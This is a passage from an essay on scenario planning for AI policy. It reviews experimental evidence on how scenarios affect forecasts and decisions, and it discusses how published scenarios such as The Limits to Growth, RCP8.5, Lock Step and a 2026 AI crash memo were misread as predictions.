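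Hobbs and colleagues themselves had doubts about a stall, because they thought that some useful new algorithms were likely before 2030 and that larger models would probably bring at least small improvements. They kept the path because scaling might hit fundamental limits, investment might fall sharply, or governments might stop development, all of which could still happen. Their historical comparison was passenger aircraft, which became much faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. A planner in 1955 who expected a plateau would have been right about that, even if the speed they assumed was too low.

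A stall therefore still belongs in a set of AI worlds, but it has to begin from a higher level. Canada's "AI Stall" has the same problem because it refers to "today". The ministry could define its slow world as one in which the best systems stop improving at the level shown by the latest tests, record the date, and revise the level each year. Its staff would then have to ask how many claims clerks an insurer needs when AI can complete a 12-hour software task in half of its attempts, and whether that success rate is good enough for paying claims.

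## Does scenario planning improve judgement and decisions?

A well-built set of worlds is worth the effort only if people think or decide better after using it. The labour ministry's staff might notice futures and options they had missed, or get better at judging how likely events are. The retraining programme might also do more good, so that fewer clerks are out of work in 2030. Experiments provide some evidence that scenarios broaden people's thinking. They conflict on whether scenarios improve judgements of likelihood, and some found that scenarios made those judgements worse. Hardly anyone has measured whether using scenarios leads to better results, such as lower unemployment.

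### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Most people are too confident in their estimates. If managers give many ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain the true figure, about nine in ten should contain it, but people tend to make such ranges too narrow. Supporters of scenario planning hope that a few contrasting futures will remind people how an estimate could go wrong.

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker tested scenario planning on MBA students. They chose business questions, such as a company's market share or profit margin, and gave a best estimate with a range around it. After using scenarios, they widened their ranges. He attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, which leads people to find a detailed story more probable than they should and so counteracts another bias, their excessive trust in a single number.

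Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges only because they thought about the question a second time. A wider range is also not always better. A forecast that a company's market share will be between 0 and 100 per cent is certain to be right but useless. To know whether the students had become better *calibrated*, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right, someone would have to compare their ranges with what happened.

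Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group and got the opposite result. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast such things as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none. The forecasts are for the 2040s, so nobody can check their accuracy yet. But it is hard to see how reading an invented story could justify more confidence about a murder rate 50 years away.

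Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the two results may differ because of the control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their subject. They also ran their own tests on experts at three one-day workshops, where American transport agencies asked company heads, transport executives and government planners how to invest in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of professions in each. The experts discussed their scenario in a group and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon they compared the verdicts from all the scenarios.

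At a scenario workshop for an ocean port, experts changed 198 of their 285 judgements about particular investments, either by reversing their advice or by becoming more or less sure of it. Yet their average confidence hardly changed, from 81.1 per cent before the exercise to 81.4 per cent afterwards.

### Do scenarios open people's minds?

The experts tended to move towards investments that suited their scenario. At the port, 47 per cent of all changes after the morning session favoured the investment in question and 53 per cent were unfavourable. The favourable share was 63 per cent for investments that the group had voted useful in its scenario, and the unfavourable share was 69 per cent for those it had voted wasteful.

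This comparison is partly circular. An expert who came to like a new rail line during the discussion would probably vote for it and also support it in the questionnaire. If the effect is real, it also has a drawback, because a single scenario can steer people. Officials who spend a morning on a scenario in which AI overtakes every expert will probably come to prefer the policies that work in it. The British health department dropped both of the government's slow-progress scenarios, so its staff got no such push in the other direction.

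Experts at a state transport department changed only 36 per cent of the judgements they had been most certain about, compared with almost 70 per cent of the rest. Phadnis and colleagues note that people may discount a scenario that contradicts what they already expect. Scenarios may therefore have the least effect on the managers who most need to reconsider.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, is the best evidence that scenarios change what people want to do. Its 27 experts chose among four ways to invest in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. The least flexible option was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money for that kind and decide later. The experts chose specific projects 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent of the time after seeing all the scenarios. The second most flexible option rose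 from 12 to 23 per cent of choices. The labour ministry would make a similar move if it replaced its two-year accounting course with shorter courses and a reserve.

Here too there was no control group, so a day of discussion with colleagues from other industries might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The statistical test also treated the 351 answers from each round as independent, although each expert had given 13 of them, so the result is less certain than the test suggests. Flexibility is also not always an improvement, because if a bridge is about to fail, it is better to spend money on repairs than to keep it in reserve.

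*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) studied *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. A minister might approve a retraining scheme when told it keeps 600 of 1,000 clerks in work, but reject it when told that 400 will lose their jobs. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias, which is encouraging because the result concerns how people chose. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but this evidence is much weaker because the students rated their own decisions.

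### When scenarios make forecasts worse

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, asked 68 business students to forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets and decide how many of each to make. One group saw only graphs of demand over the past 20 weeks. The others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language. One pair described a phone with good reviews and a fair price, but also a supplier dispute that threatened production.

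| | No scenarios | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average forecast error, in units | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Average chance of meeting all demand for a product | 44.9% | 42.2% | 42.6% |
| Expected total sales, in units | 665 | 628 | 643 |
| Students' rating of the scenarios as an aid to forecasting, out of 5 | – | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The students who read scenarios made larger errors and worse production decisions. They were just as overconfident as the others, since nearly everyone in all three groups greatly underestimated how much demand could vary. Even so, the scenario readers thought the scenarios had helped them, which is a good reason to distrust studies based on participants' own opinions of whether an exercise was useful.

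Goodwin and colleagues generated the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant average of 125 units, so the latest week's movement did not help predict the next. People tend to read too much into the latest figure, and the scenarios made this worse. For the steadier products, a final week 10 units above the average raised forecasts by about 11 units among students without scenarios and by about 15 among those with them. The students with scenarios apparently believed whichever one matched the latest movement and ignored the other. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with those of a commercial forecasting program, the difference between the groups' decisions was no longer significant, so the scenarios had probably harmed the decisions by making the forecasts worse.

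The test put scenarios at a disadvantage, because demand was random and no scenario could help predict it. The students also read finished scenarios instead of building their own, and they looked only one week ahead. But AI planners could easily make the same mistake. They might find a take-off scenario most convincing after an impressive new model comes out, and a slowdown most convincing after a disappointing one.

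*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, which also concerns best-case and worst-case scenarios, reports that people made more extreme forecasts from a scenario, and were more confident in them, when they had also seen an opposite one. Each scenario describes its own possible world, so reading about a second should not change what someone expects in the first. The effect is a problem for scenario planning itself because planners deliberately choose contrasting worlds. Staff who read the British Slow Burn scenario next to Take-Off might expect more upheaval in Take-Off than if they had read it alone.

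### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

For almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes usually made better forecasts, but they did badly when they worked through scenarios.

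Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 1, as they must when exactly one outcome will happen. He then divided the outcomes into many detailed scenarios, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The probabilities for these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes (Collins, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*). Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. Econlib (2006) reports that the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and that the foxes who specialised in the country concerned made the largest errors.

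The labour ministry could make the same mistake. Suppose an analyst gives a collapse in clerical jobs by 2030 a 20 per cent chance, which leaves 80 per cent for everything else. A colleague then describes three separate routes to a collapse: insurers automate their claims departments, banks follow one another in a panic, or foreign firms with AI agents take the business. Each story seems plausible, so the analyst gives each a 15 per cent chance. The analyst's estimate for a collapse is now 45 per cent, though nobody has learned anything new about AI, and adding the 80 per cent for everything else brings the total to 125 per cent.

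Planners often correct this by scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent. In the example, that would leave the probability of a collapse at 36 per cent, still far above the original 20. Tetlock's foxes had the same trouble. Even after they adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'.

The finding about accuracy is less decisive than the one about the totals. Quebec voted against sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995, so an expert who had come to think a break-up more likely may have been reasonable. One country's survival is too little evidence to tell. The totals were wrong regardless of what happened in Canada, because the probabilities added up to 2.09 when they should have added up to 1.

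Tetlock also asked for a probability for every scenario. The Government Office for Science and CFG deliberately avoid this, so their readers cannot give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Those readers may still end up believing that every scenario is more likely than they had thought, and without numbers nobody will notice that these beliefs cannot all be right.

### Can training prevent the damage?

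Tetlock later worked on a much larger experiment, described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). It was part of a contest sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. In the contest's first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. They also varied whether people worked alone, saw other people's forecasts or worked in teams. The volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister by the end of 2011.

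Scenario training, which took about 45 minutes, taught people to imagine more futures and lay them out in decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change, and not to let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 1, as Tetlock's earlier experts had done. Probability training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

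Mellers and colleagues found that people with scenario training made more accurate forecasts than those with no training, but less accurate ones than those with probability training. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, scenario-trained people scored an average of 0.03 to 0.06 better than untrained people on forecasts made in the first week of a question, depending on how they worked. In the middle two weeks their advantage was 0.01 at most, while probability training still gave an advantage of 0.03 to 0.05. Imagining more futures may help most when there is little news to go on. That would suit AI planning, but the differences are small and the researchers did not test this explanation.

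This experiment is the best evidence that scenarios can improve forecasts, because the researchers assigned people at random and compared their forecasts with what happened. It cannot separate the benefit of imagining futures from the benefit of the warnings about probability. Both take little time to teach, so a planning office might as well teach them together, but probability training is the better choice if there is time for only one course.

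The questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, but the ministry needs to know about 2030. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said his earlier tournaments had included questions about five years ahead. On those questions, hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance, and those who did were no more accurate than a simple projection of past trends. Better training might therefore improve the ministry's judgements about what AI will do by next spring but do little for its judgements about 2030.

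### Do organisations do better?

Wack wanted scenarios to change how a whole management team saw its business, so individual forecasts are only part of the case for them. In *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, Hodgkinson and Wright describe an exercise in which they acted as consultants and failed to bring about such a change. The managers became openly sceptical or withdrew, and the mood turned hostile. Hodgkinson and Wright argue that popular management writing makes such exercises seem always to succeed. Because few people publish their failures, other organisations may start similar exercises without knowing their limits.

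O'Keefe and Wright, in *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, found another failure at a company, using its documents, interviews with its top managers and evidence of what happened afterwards. The scenarios may have been good, but the chief executive did not want to act on them. He kept to his existing strategy despite strong pressure to change it.

It may be possible to spot such organisations in advance. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares Hodgkinson and Wright's failed exercise with a successful one and finds useful clues in interviews held before the workshops. The warning signs are managers defending a failing strategy, putting off a difficult choice or passing responsibility to someone else. Two cases are too few to show that such interviews would predict failure elsewhere, and a consultant who already knows how an exercise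 ended can easily find signs of it in the interviews. Still, interviews cost much less than a workshop for senior officials.

Companies that use scenarios seem to perform better. In *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?* (2001), Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis linked scenario planning to faster growth, higher profitability and a higher return on capital. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, strong companies may be more likely to practise it. A profitable firm can afford a planning department, and one short of cash may cut its planners first. To test this, researchers would need to follow similar companies from before some of them adopted the method, or choose at random which ones received help with it.

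Most other evidence on organisations is weaker. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that a scenario of a deregulated, global market, called "Brave New World", persuaded managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. Nobody knows whether they would have done so anyway. In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019) asked people in four organisations, before and after a scenario exercise, how agile they thought their organisation was, but not how well it performed. The difference matters because participants can misjudge what an exercise has done for them, as Goodwin's students did when they praised the scenarios that had misled them.

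Reviewers have found little evidence on whether scenario planning improves judgement and decisions. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* rules out a meta-analysis, which would statistically combine the results of many studies, because virtually no studies have large samples. Oliver (2023), in *Scenario Planning*, calls the evidence that organisations successfully turn scenarios into strategy "tenuous".

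### How well do students and managers stand in for AI policymakers?

Students are poor substitutes for policy teams in most respects. They work on the task for an hour or two, have no career at stake and will not have to defend their answer to a minister. A policy team has months and can call in specialists. Experiments on students are useful for revealing how scenarios can mislead people, but the size of the effect in Goodwin's demand forecasts is a poor guide to how large it would be in a ministry.

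The freight experts' situation is much closer to that of AI officials. They advised public agencies on expensive, long-lived investments and knew that the agencies would consider their answers. But they were not responsible for the decisions, and they were judging roads and ports, which change slowly and which many of them had used for years. AI officials have to judge a technology that may have changed considerably since their last meeting. Officials without a settled view would probably be easier to sway than the freight experts, which could improve or worsen their judgement. Those whose minister has already promised an AI strategy may behave more like the managers in the failed exercises.

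Tetlock's result probably applies best to AI advisers, because his participants were experts on politics and economics, and some specialised in the country they were judging. Specialist knowledge did not protect them, perhaps because people who know a lot about a country can more easily imagine how it might fall apart. The same could be true of people who know a lot about AI.

A ministry could find out more by randomly dividing 60 of its officials into two groups. Both would get the same evidence about AI and a day to discuss it, but only one would get scenarios. Afterwards, each official would propose a retraining budget and give probabilities for 20 events in the coming year. Reviewers who did not know the officials' groups could judge whether the budgets allowed for different futures, and a year later the ministry could score the forecasts. Unlike the freight workshops, this trial would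 separate the effect of the scenarios from that of a day spent thinking about the future, though it could not show whether more clerks would have jobs in 2030.

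## What goes wrong when scenarios are read as predictions?

The people in those experiments read scenarios because a researcher or an employer had asked them to. Once a scenario is public, journalists, politicians and investors can quote it without the others in its set. Readers who see only that one often treat it as a forecast, and its authors then have to answer for a claim they did not make.

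### Why a detailed story seems likely

Suppose the labour ministry's staff write a story in which half the country's claims clerks lose their jobs by 2030. The story has ten steps: AI agents learn to read medical invoices, one insurer tries them on small claims, the regulator allows it, rivals copy the insurer, and so on. Each step has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. Few readers would dispute any single step, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

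The job losses are more likely than the story, because clerks could also lose their jobs in other ways. So a reader can be wrong to believe the whole story because every step is convincing, or wrong to stop worrying about clerks because the regulator says no and the story fails.

Adding a detail can never make a story more probable. A flood caused by an earthquake is one kind of flood, so it cannot be more probable than a flood from any cause. People who judge the detailed version more probable commit the *conjunction fallacy*. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professionals do this too. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

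One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break would occur. Tversky and Kahneman also asked a question about oil and put similar questions to 245 students. The table gives geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high guesses do not dominate.

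| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% drop in American oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same drop: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

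Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none gave contradictory answers. The invasion may have reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic crisis that the first had overlooked, in which case the first group's 0.14 per cent was the worse estimate. But Tversky and Kahneman also found the error when people could compare the two statements directly. They asked 115 students whether a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. Fifty-eight per cent chose the second. Only 29 per cent of another group made the equivalent mistake when the heart attack and the age were attributed to different men. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have made the longer statement persuasive, and scenario writers supply such links throughout.

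Even without a written story, imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that people then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. But Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that students who tried to imagine catching a disease with vague, unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. AI planners may therefore overestimate the likelihood of futures made up of familiar scenes, such as redundancies at an insurer, and underestimate the likelihood of futures that are hard to picture, such as a world with several rival superintelligences.

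Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to judge probability.

### *The Limits to Growth*

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at MIT wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists. Their computer model, which the British transport planners later cited, calculated how population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources might affect one another up to 2100. In the "standard run", people go on behaving much as they had before. Industry grows until resources become too costly to extract, and output and then population fall during the twenty-first century. When the team doubled the initial resources, pollution caused the decline instead. In other runs, people limit births and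 industrial growth early enough for the world to settle into a steady state. The team explained that the graphs showed how the system tended to behave and were not exact predictions for particular years.

Much of the later misreading of *The Limits to Growth* came from a table of minerals. Known oil reserves would last 31 years at the current rate of use, or 20 years if use kept growing by 3.9 per cent a year. With the same growth, five times as much oil would last only 50 years. Meadows and colleagues wanted to show how quickly steady growth uses up even a large extra reserve. Critics cited the 20-year figure without the 50-year one and said the book had predicted that oil would run out by 1992. Read the same way, the table predicted that gold would run out by 1981. *Forbes* printed a list of such dates in 1989.

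The book did contain a different forecast. Meadows and colleagues concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that a sudden decline would probably follow. It was fair to attack that claim, and in 1973 a group at the University of Sussex showed that the model no longer collapsed if they assumed steady progress in finding resources and controlling pollution. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared the model with 30 years of data and found that the standard run fitted best of the three he tested. But the decline in that run had hardly begun, so his comparison could not test whether the decline would happen.

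The debate should have been about the model's assumptions, not the gold prediction. Anyone who heard that the gold prediction had failed could ignore the book without asking whether technology would improve fast enough.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have revised their scenarios several times since the 1980s. They run each set through many climate models in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and the results feed into the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) explains that each new set has to match what has happened since the last one.

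| Set | Year it joins the observed record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| James Hansen and colleagues, 1988 | 1984 | Three scenarios, called A, B and C |
| SRES, for CMIP3 | 2000 | Four families of social and economic storylines |
| Representative concentration pathways (RCPs), for CMIP5 | 2005 | Four pathways, named for how much extra heating they reach by 2100 |
| Shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), for CMIP6 | 2014 | Five storylines, which modellers combined with levels of heating |
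| CMIP7 set | 2023 | Seven scenarios, from Very Low to High |

People were misreading sets of scenarios long before RCP8.5 existed. In 1998 Patrick Michaels, a critic of mainstream climate science, showed a committee of the US Congress only Hansen's highest scenario and said the forecast had failed, though Hansen had called the middle one the most plausible.

In RCP8.5, human activity adds 8.5 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. According to RealClimate, the modellers wanted four pathways that covered 99 per cent of the scenarios in the literature, so that climate modellers could start work while others wrote the social histories behind the pathways. RCP8.5 was the highest of the four. The 2011 paper that presented it has the phrase "comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions" in its title.

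It was also the only one of the four with no climate policy, which made it easy to mistake for what would happen if governments did nothing. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that scientific and popular writers widely called it "business as usual". But a world without climate policy could also have much lower emissions, for instance if solar power became cheaper than coal.

Reading a scenario as a prediction matters most when someone uses it as a baseline. Suppose climate damage would cost a country 10 per cent of its output under RCP8.5, 4 per cent under present policies and 2 per cent under a stricter policy. An economist who takes RCP8.5 as the baseline will credit the stricter policy with saving 8 per cent of output, when it would save only 2 per cent compared with present policies. An engineer can still validly use RCP8.5 to test whether a dam could survive an extreme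 future.

In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop presenting the worst-case climate scenario as the most likely outcome. They pointed out that this scenario, RCP8.5, requires coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century, while existing policies were expected to lead to about 3 °C of warming.

The replies defended RCP8.5 on different grounds. The climate scientist Michael Mann criticised the comment on his website the day it appeared. His post, *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (Mann 2020), contrasted the 3 °C with the considerably higher range of 3 to 5 °C usually cited from IPCC projections. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm et al. 2020) argued that total emissions since 2005 had followed RCP8.5 closely. That is weak support, because the pathways differ little in their first 15 years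 but enormously by 2100. By the same method, two of the more moderate SSP scenarios fit near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5.

In 2021 Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, said it "remains 100% accurate" to call RCP8.5 a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies in place (quoted in Pielke 2026, *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*). But by 2021 many governments had climate policies, so a world with none was no longer business as usual.

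The new set drops the old high end. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, write that its emissions "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policy and recent emission trends. They call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible, which they acknowledge is a subjective judgement. Their new High scenario is meant to be "as high as plausible". They judge its plausibility assuming that climate change does no damage to the economy, because other researchers will use the results to calculate that damage, and this assumption matters most in the hottest scenarios.

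Lower emissions do not rule out severe warming. The *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from WCRP, which runs the project, says warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 in the new high-end scenario, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. That possibility is a better reason to study an extremely hot world than the claim that emissions are following RCP8.5.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster report in *On the death of RCP8.5* that when the news spread in May 2026, Donald Trump posted that a UN committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Pielke, a longstanding critic of the scenario, wrote that the old scenarios "describe impossible futures" and that research using them has no sound basis. Van Vuuren and colleagues had called them implausible, not impossible, and only in light of events that nobody could have known about in 2007, when work on the pathways began.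 Pielke disputes that these events made the scenarios implausible. Even if he is right and RCP8.5 was a poor worst case from the start, it was not a forecast.

RealClimate said that the outcry was in bad faith and that the revision was routine. That is a fair account of the revision, but it does not excuse the people who called RCP8.5 "business as usual". They had presented a scenario as something close to a forecast, which made it much easier for a president to say that the forecast had failed.

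### Lock Step and the charge of a plot

In May 2010 the Rockefeller Foundation and the consultancy Global Business Network published *Scenarios for the Future of Technology and International Development*. Peter Schwartz, who had led Shell's scenario team after Wack, co-founded the consultancy. The booklet describes four worlds, made by combining two uncertainties: how closely countries align politically and economically, and how well societies adapt to change.

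In the world called "Lock Step", an influenza virus from wild geese spreads in 2012. It infects nearly a fifth of the world's population and kills 8 million people in seven months. Governments make people wear masks and check their temperatures at stations and supermarkets, then keep their new powers after the pandemic passes. Eventually citizens begin to resist.

When governments imposed lockdowns against covid-19 in 2020, people on social media shared the story as a leaked plan, often calling it "Operation Lockstep". Fact-checkers at several news organisations replied that it was a planning exercise. Epidemiologists had been warning of a pandemic for years, and China had used quarantines against SARS in 2003, so an author in 2010 could imagine a pandemic and quarantines without secret knowledge.

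The rest of the booklet is the best evidence against the charge. In "Hack Attack", another of its four worlds, a bomb kills 13,000 people at the 2012 Olympics, but there was no such bombing at the London Games. The four worlds also contradict one another, so nobody could have planned to bring about all of them. But the posts discussed only one story, so readers who had not seen the other three lacked this evidence.

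*The Limits to Growth* drew criticism because events it described did not happen. Lock Step drew suspicion after its scenario partly came true, and an AI company that publishes a story about an AI-enabled attack could face the same suspicion after a real attack.

### A memo from June 2028

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic collapse. In the scenario, AI improves, companies lay off office workers, the workers spend less, and struggling companies buy more AI to save money. Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026) reports that unemployment in the scenario reaches 10.2 per cent and that defaults on mortgages and private-equity loans worsen the downturn. The preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence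 Crisis* reproduces, calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction".

On Monday the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 1 per cent and a large software fund fell by more than 4 per cent, according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit published as *Citrini Founder Shocked His AI Prediction Spurred Stocks Selloff*. Shares in companies the memo names, such as DoorDash and American Express, also fell. James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, said he would not have made the memo free if he had expected it to move share prices. His firm had not bet against any of the companies in the memo. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this was perhaps the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

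Investors also had other reasons to sell that Monday. They were worried about tariffs and geopolitics, and the AI company Anthropic had announced a tool for COBOL, an old programming language that banks still use. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* reports that IBM, which sells the mainframe computers that run such programs, fell by 13.2 per cent after that announcement. American software shares had fallen 24 per cent since the start of the year, according to Reuters, and Monday's fall was only a small part of that. Shares recovered on Tuesday, and by mid-March the software fund had risen more than 10 per cent from its low, according to *Technology is rain* (Gouws, 2026).

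An investor can sell shares because of a scenario without misreading it as a prediction. Suppose a software share is worth $100 if there is no crisis and $40 if there is one. An investor who gives the crisis a 2 per cent chance should pay $98.80. If the investor reads the memo and raises that chance to 10 per cent, the right price drops to $94, a fall of nearly 5 per cent. But this requires a fivefold rise in the estimated chance, and the memo offered an argument with hardly any new evidence about the economy.

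Some investors may also have sold because they expected others to sell, which could explain both the speed of the fall and the quick recovery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities soon accused Citrini of ignoring basic economics. One fund manager told Reuters that he would take the memo "seriously, not literally", which is roughly how scenarios should be read.

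### Taking the middle for the forecast

A set with a low, a middle and a high scenario encourages readers to take the middle one as the expected future. Sometimes they are right, as with Hansen's scenario B. But the middle depends on which extremes the authors chose. Suppose the labour ministry has three worlds, in which 5, 20 and 60 per cent of clerical jobs disappear. A planner who wants a single figure will probably choose 20. If a colleague then adds a fourth world, in which 90 per cent disappear, the planner's estimate doubles to 40, the midpoint between the two central worlds.

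People will be tempted to read the new climate scenarios in the same way. Van Vuuren and colleagues base the medium levels of warming on current policy, and they expect people to consider the extremes less likely than the scenarios between them. They give no probabilities, and researchers still disagree about whether anyone should. A city that builds its drains for the Medium scenario would be making a choice about risk that van Vuuren and colleagues did not make for it. A ministry would also be making its own choice about risk if it budgeted for continued AI progress because that trajectory lies between a slowdown and a take-off.

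A two-by-two matrix has no middle world, but readers may still settle on the most frightening world or the most familiar one, as the retail and freight group did with Perpetual Motion.

### When publication changes what happens

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it will fail and withdraw their money. He called this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. A scenario can also fulfil itself if enough people act on it. In Citrini's memo, software companies default on their loans. If lenders who read it had refused to renew such loans, some companies would have failed whether or not AI could replace their products. City AM reports that shares in private capital firms that had lent heavily to software companies fell that Monday. The shares would have had to stay down much longer to cause such failures.

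Similarly, if officials read in an arms race scenario that a rival government will rush to build superintelligence, they may decide to start first. This worry also applies to *AI 2027*.

A scenario can also help prevent the future it describes. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite the emergence of climate policy as one reason for dropping the old high end. Warnings based on RCP8.5 may have helped bring about some of that policy, though nobody can say how much, since governments also acted on other evidence and cheaper solar panels helped. To the extent that the warnings did help, RCP8.5 is now implausible partly because people took it seriously, and it is a mistake to count that as a failed prediction.

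The labour ministry could cause either effect. If it publishes its story about claims clerks, students may avoid insurance courses, and insurers that cannot find clerks will automate sooner. Or insurers may read that customers will hate automated refusals and decide to keep their staff. The ministry cannot prevent such reactions, but before publishing, it can consider who might act on each world and whether their actions would make it more likely. A bad world that officials can prevent is a good one to publish. A story that gives banks or rival armies a reason to move first needs more care, and the ministry might do better to discuss it privately.

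### Does it help to say "not a prediction"?

Each publication in these cases included some kind of disclaimer or other scenarios, but neither prevented the misreading. Citrini's disclaimer was hard to miss in the preface, yet the headline on NDTV Profit's story about van Geelen's surprise still calls his memo a "prediction". Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened some listeners even though announcers occasionally said it was drama. Historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, so the play is a doubtful example of mass delusion, but it does show that a notice is useless to people who tune in late. A disclaimer in a preface is equally useless to someone who receives one paragraph of a memo in a WhatsApp group.

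These cases cannot show that disclaimers are worthless, because readers who heed them don't get news coverage. A disclaimer also gives the author an honest answer to critics. But readers learn from it only what the story isn't, and have to guess what it is. "Business as usual" caught on partly because it described what the scenario was, although wrongly. A better label for RCP8.5 would have been "the top of the published range, with no climate policy". That is short enough to go in the scenario's name or on every graph, where people who quote the scenario are more likely to keep it.

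A disclaimer also doesn't change how a detailed story affects people's judgement. In the Istanbul experiment, nobody claimed that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. Yet one group of forecasters rated an invasion together with a suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations as more likely than another group rated the suspension alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, argues in *Burdensome Details* that people may correct themselves when they see the two versions side by side, but that this fixes the error only in that case. Readers of a published scenario usually see only the detailed version.

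Tversky and Kahneman found that changing how the question is asked works better, at least on a simple problem. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65 per cent of the students made it higher. That share fell to 31 per cent when students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, to 25 per cent when they answered in numbers of men out of 100, and to 11 per cent with both changes.

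The ministry could use both in its booklet. Before the story about claims clerks, the booklet could ask readers to imagine 100 possible versions of 2030 and write down how many have AI agents that can read medical invoices reliably. It could then ask in how many of those the regulator also lets insurers use the agents unsupervised, and in how many of that smaller group rival insurers follow. AI policy outcomes are harder to count than heart attacks, so the benefit may be smaller. But readers would see the number shrink at each step before they read that the clerks lose their jobs.

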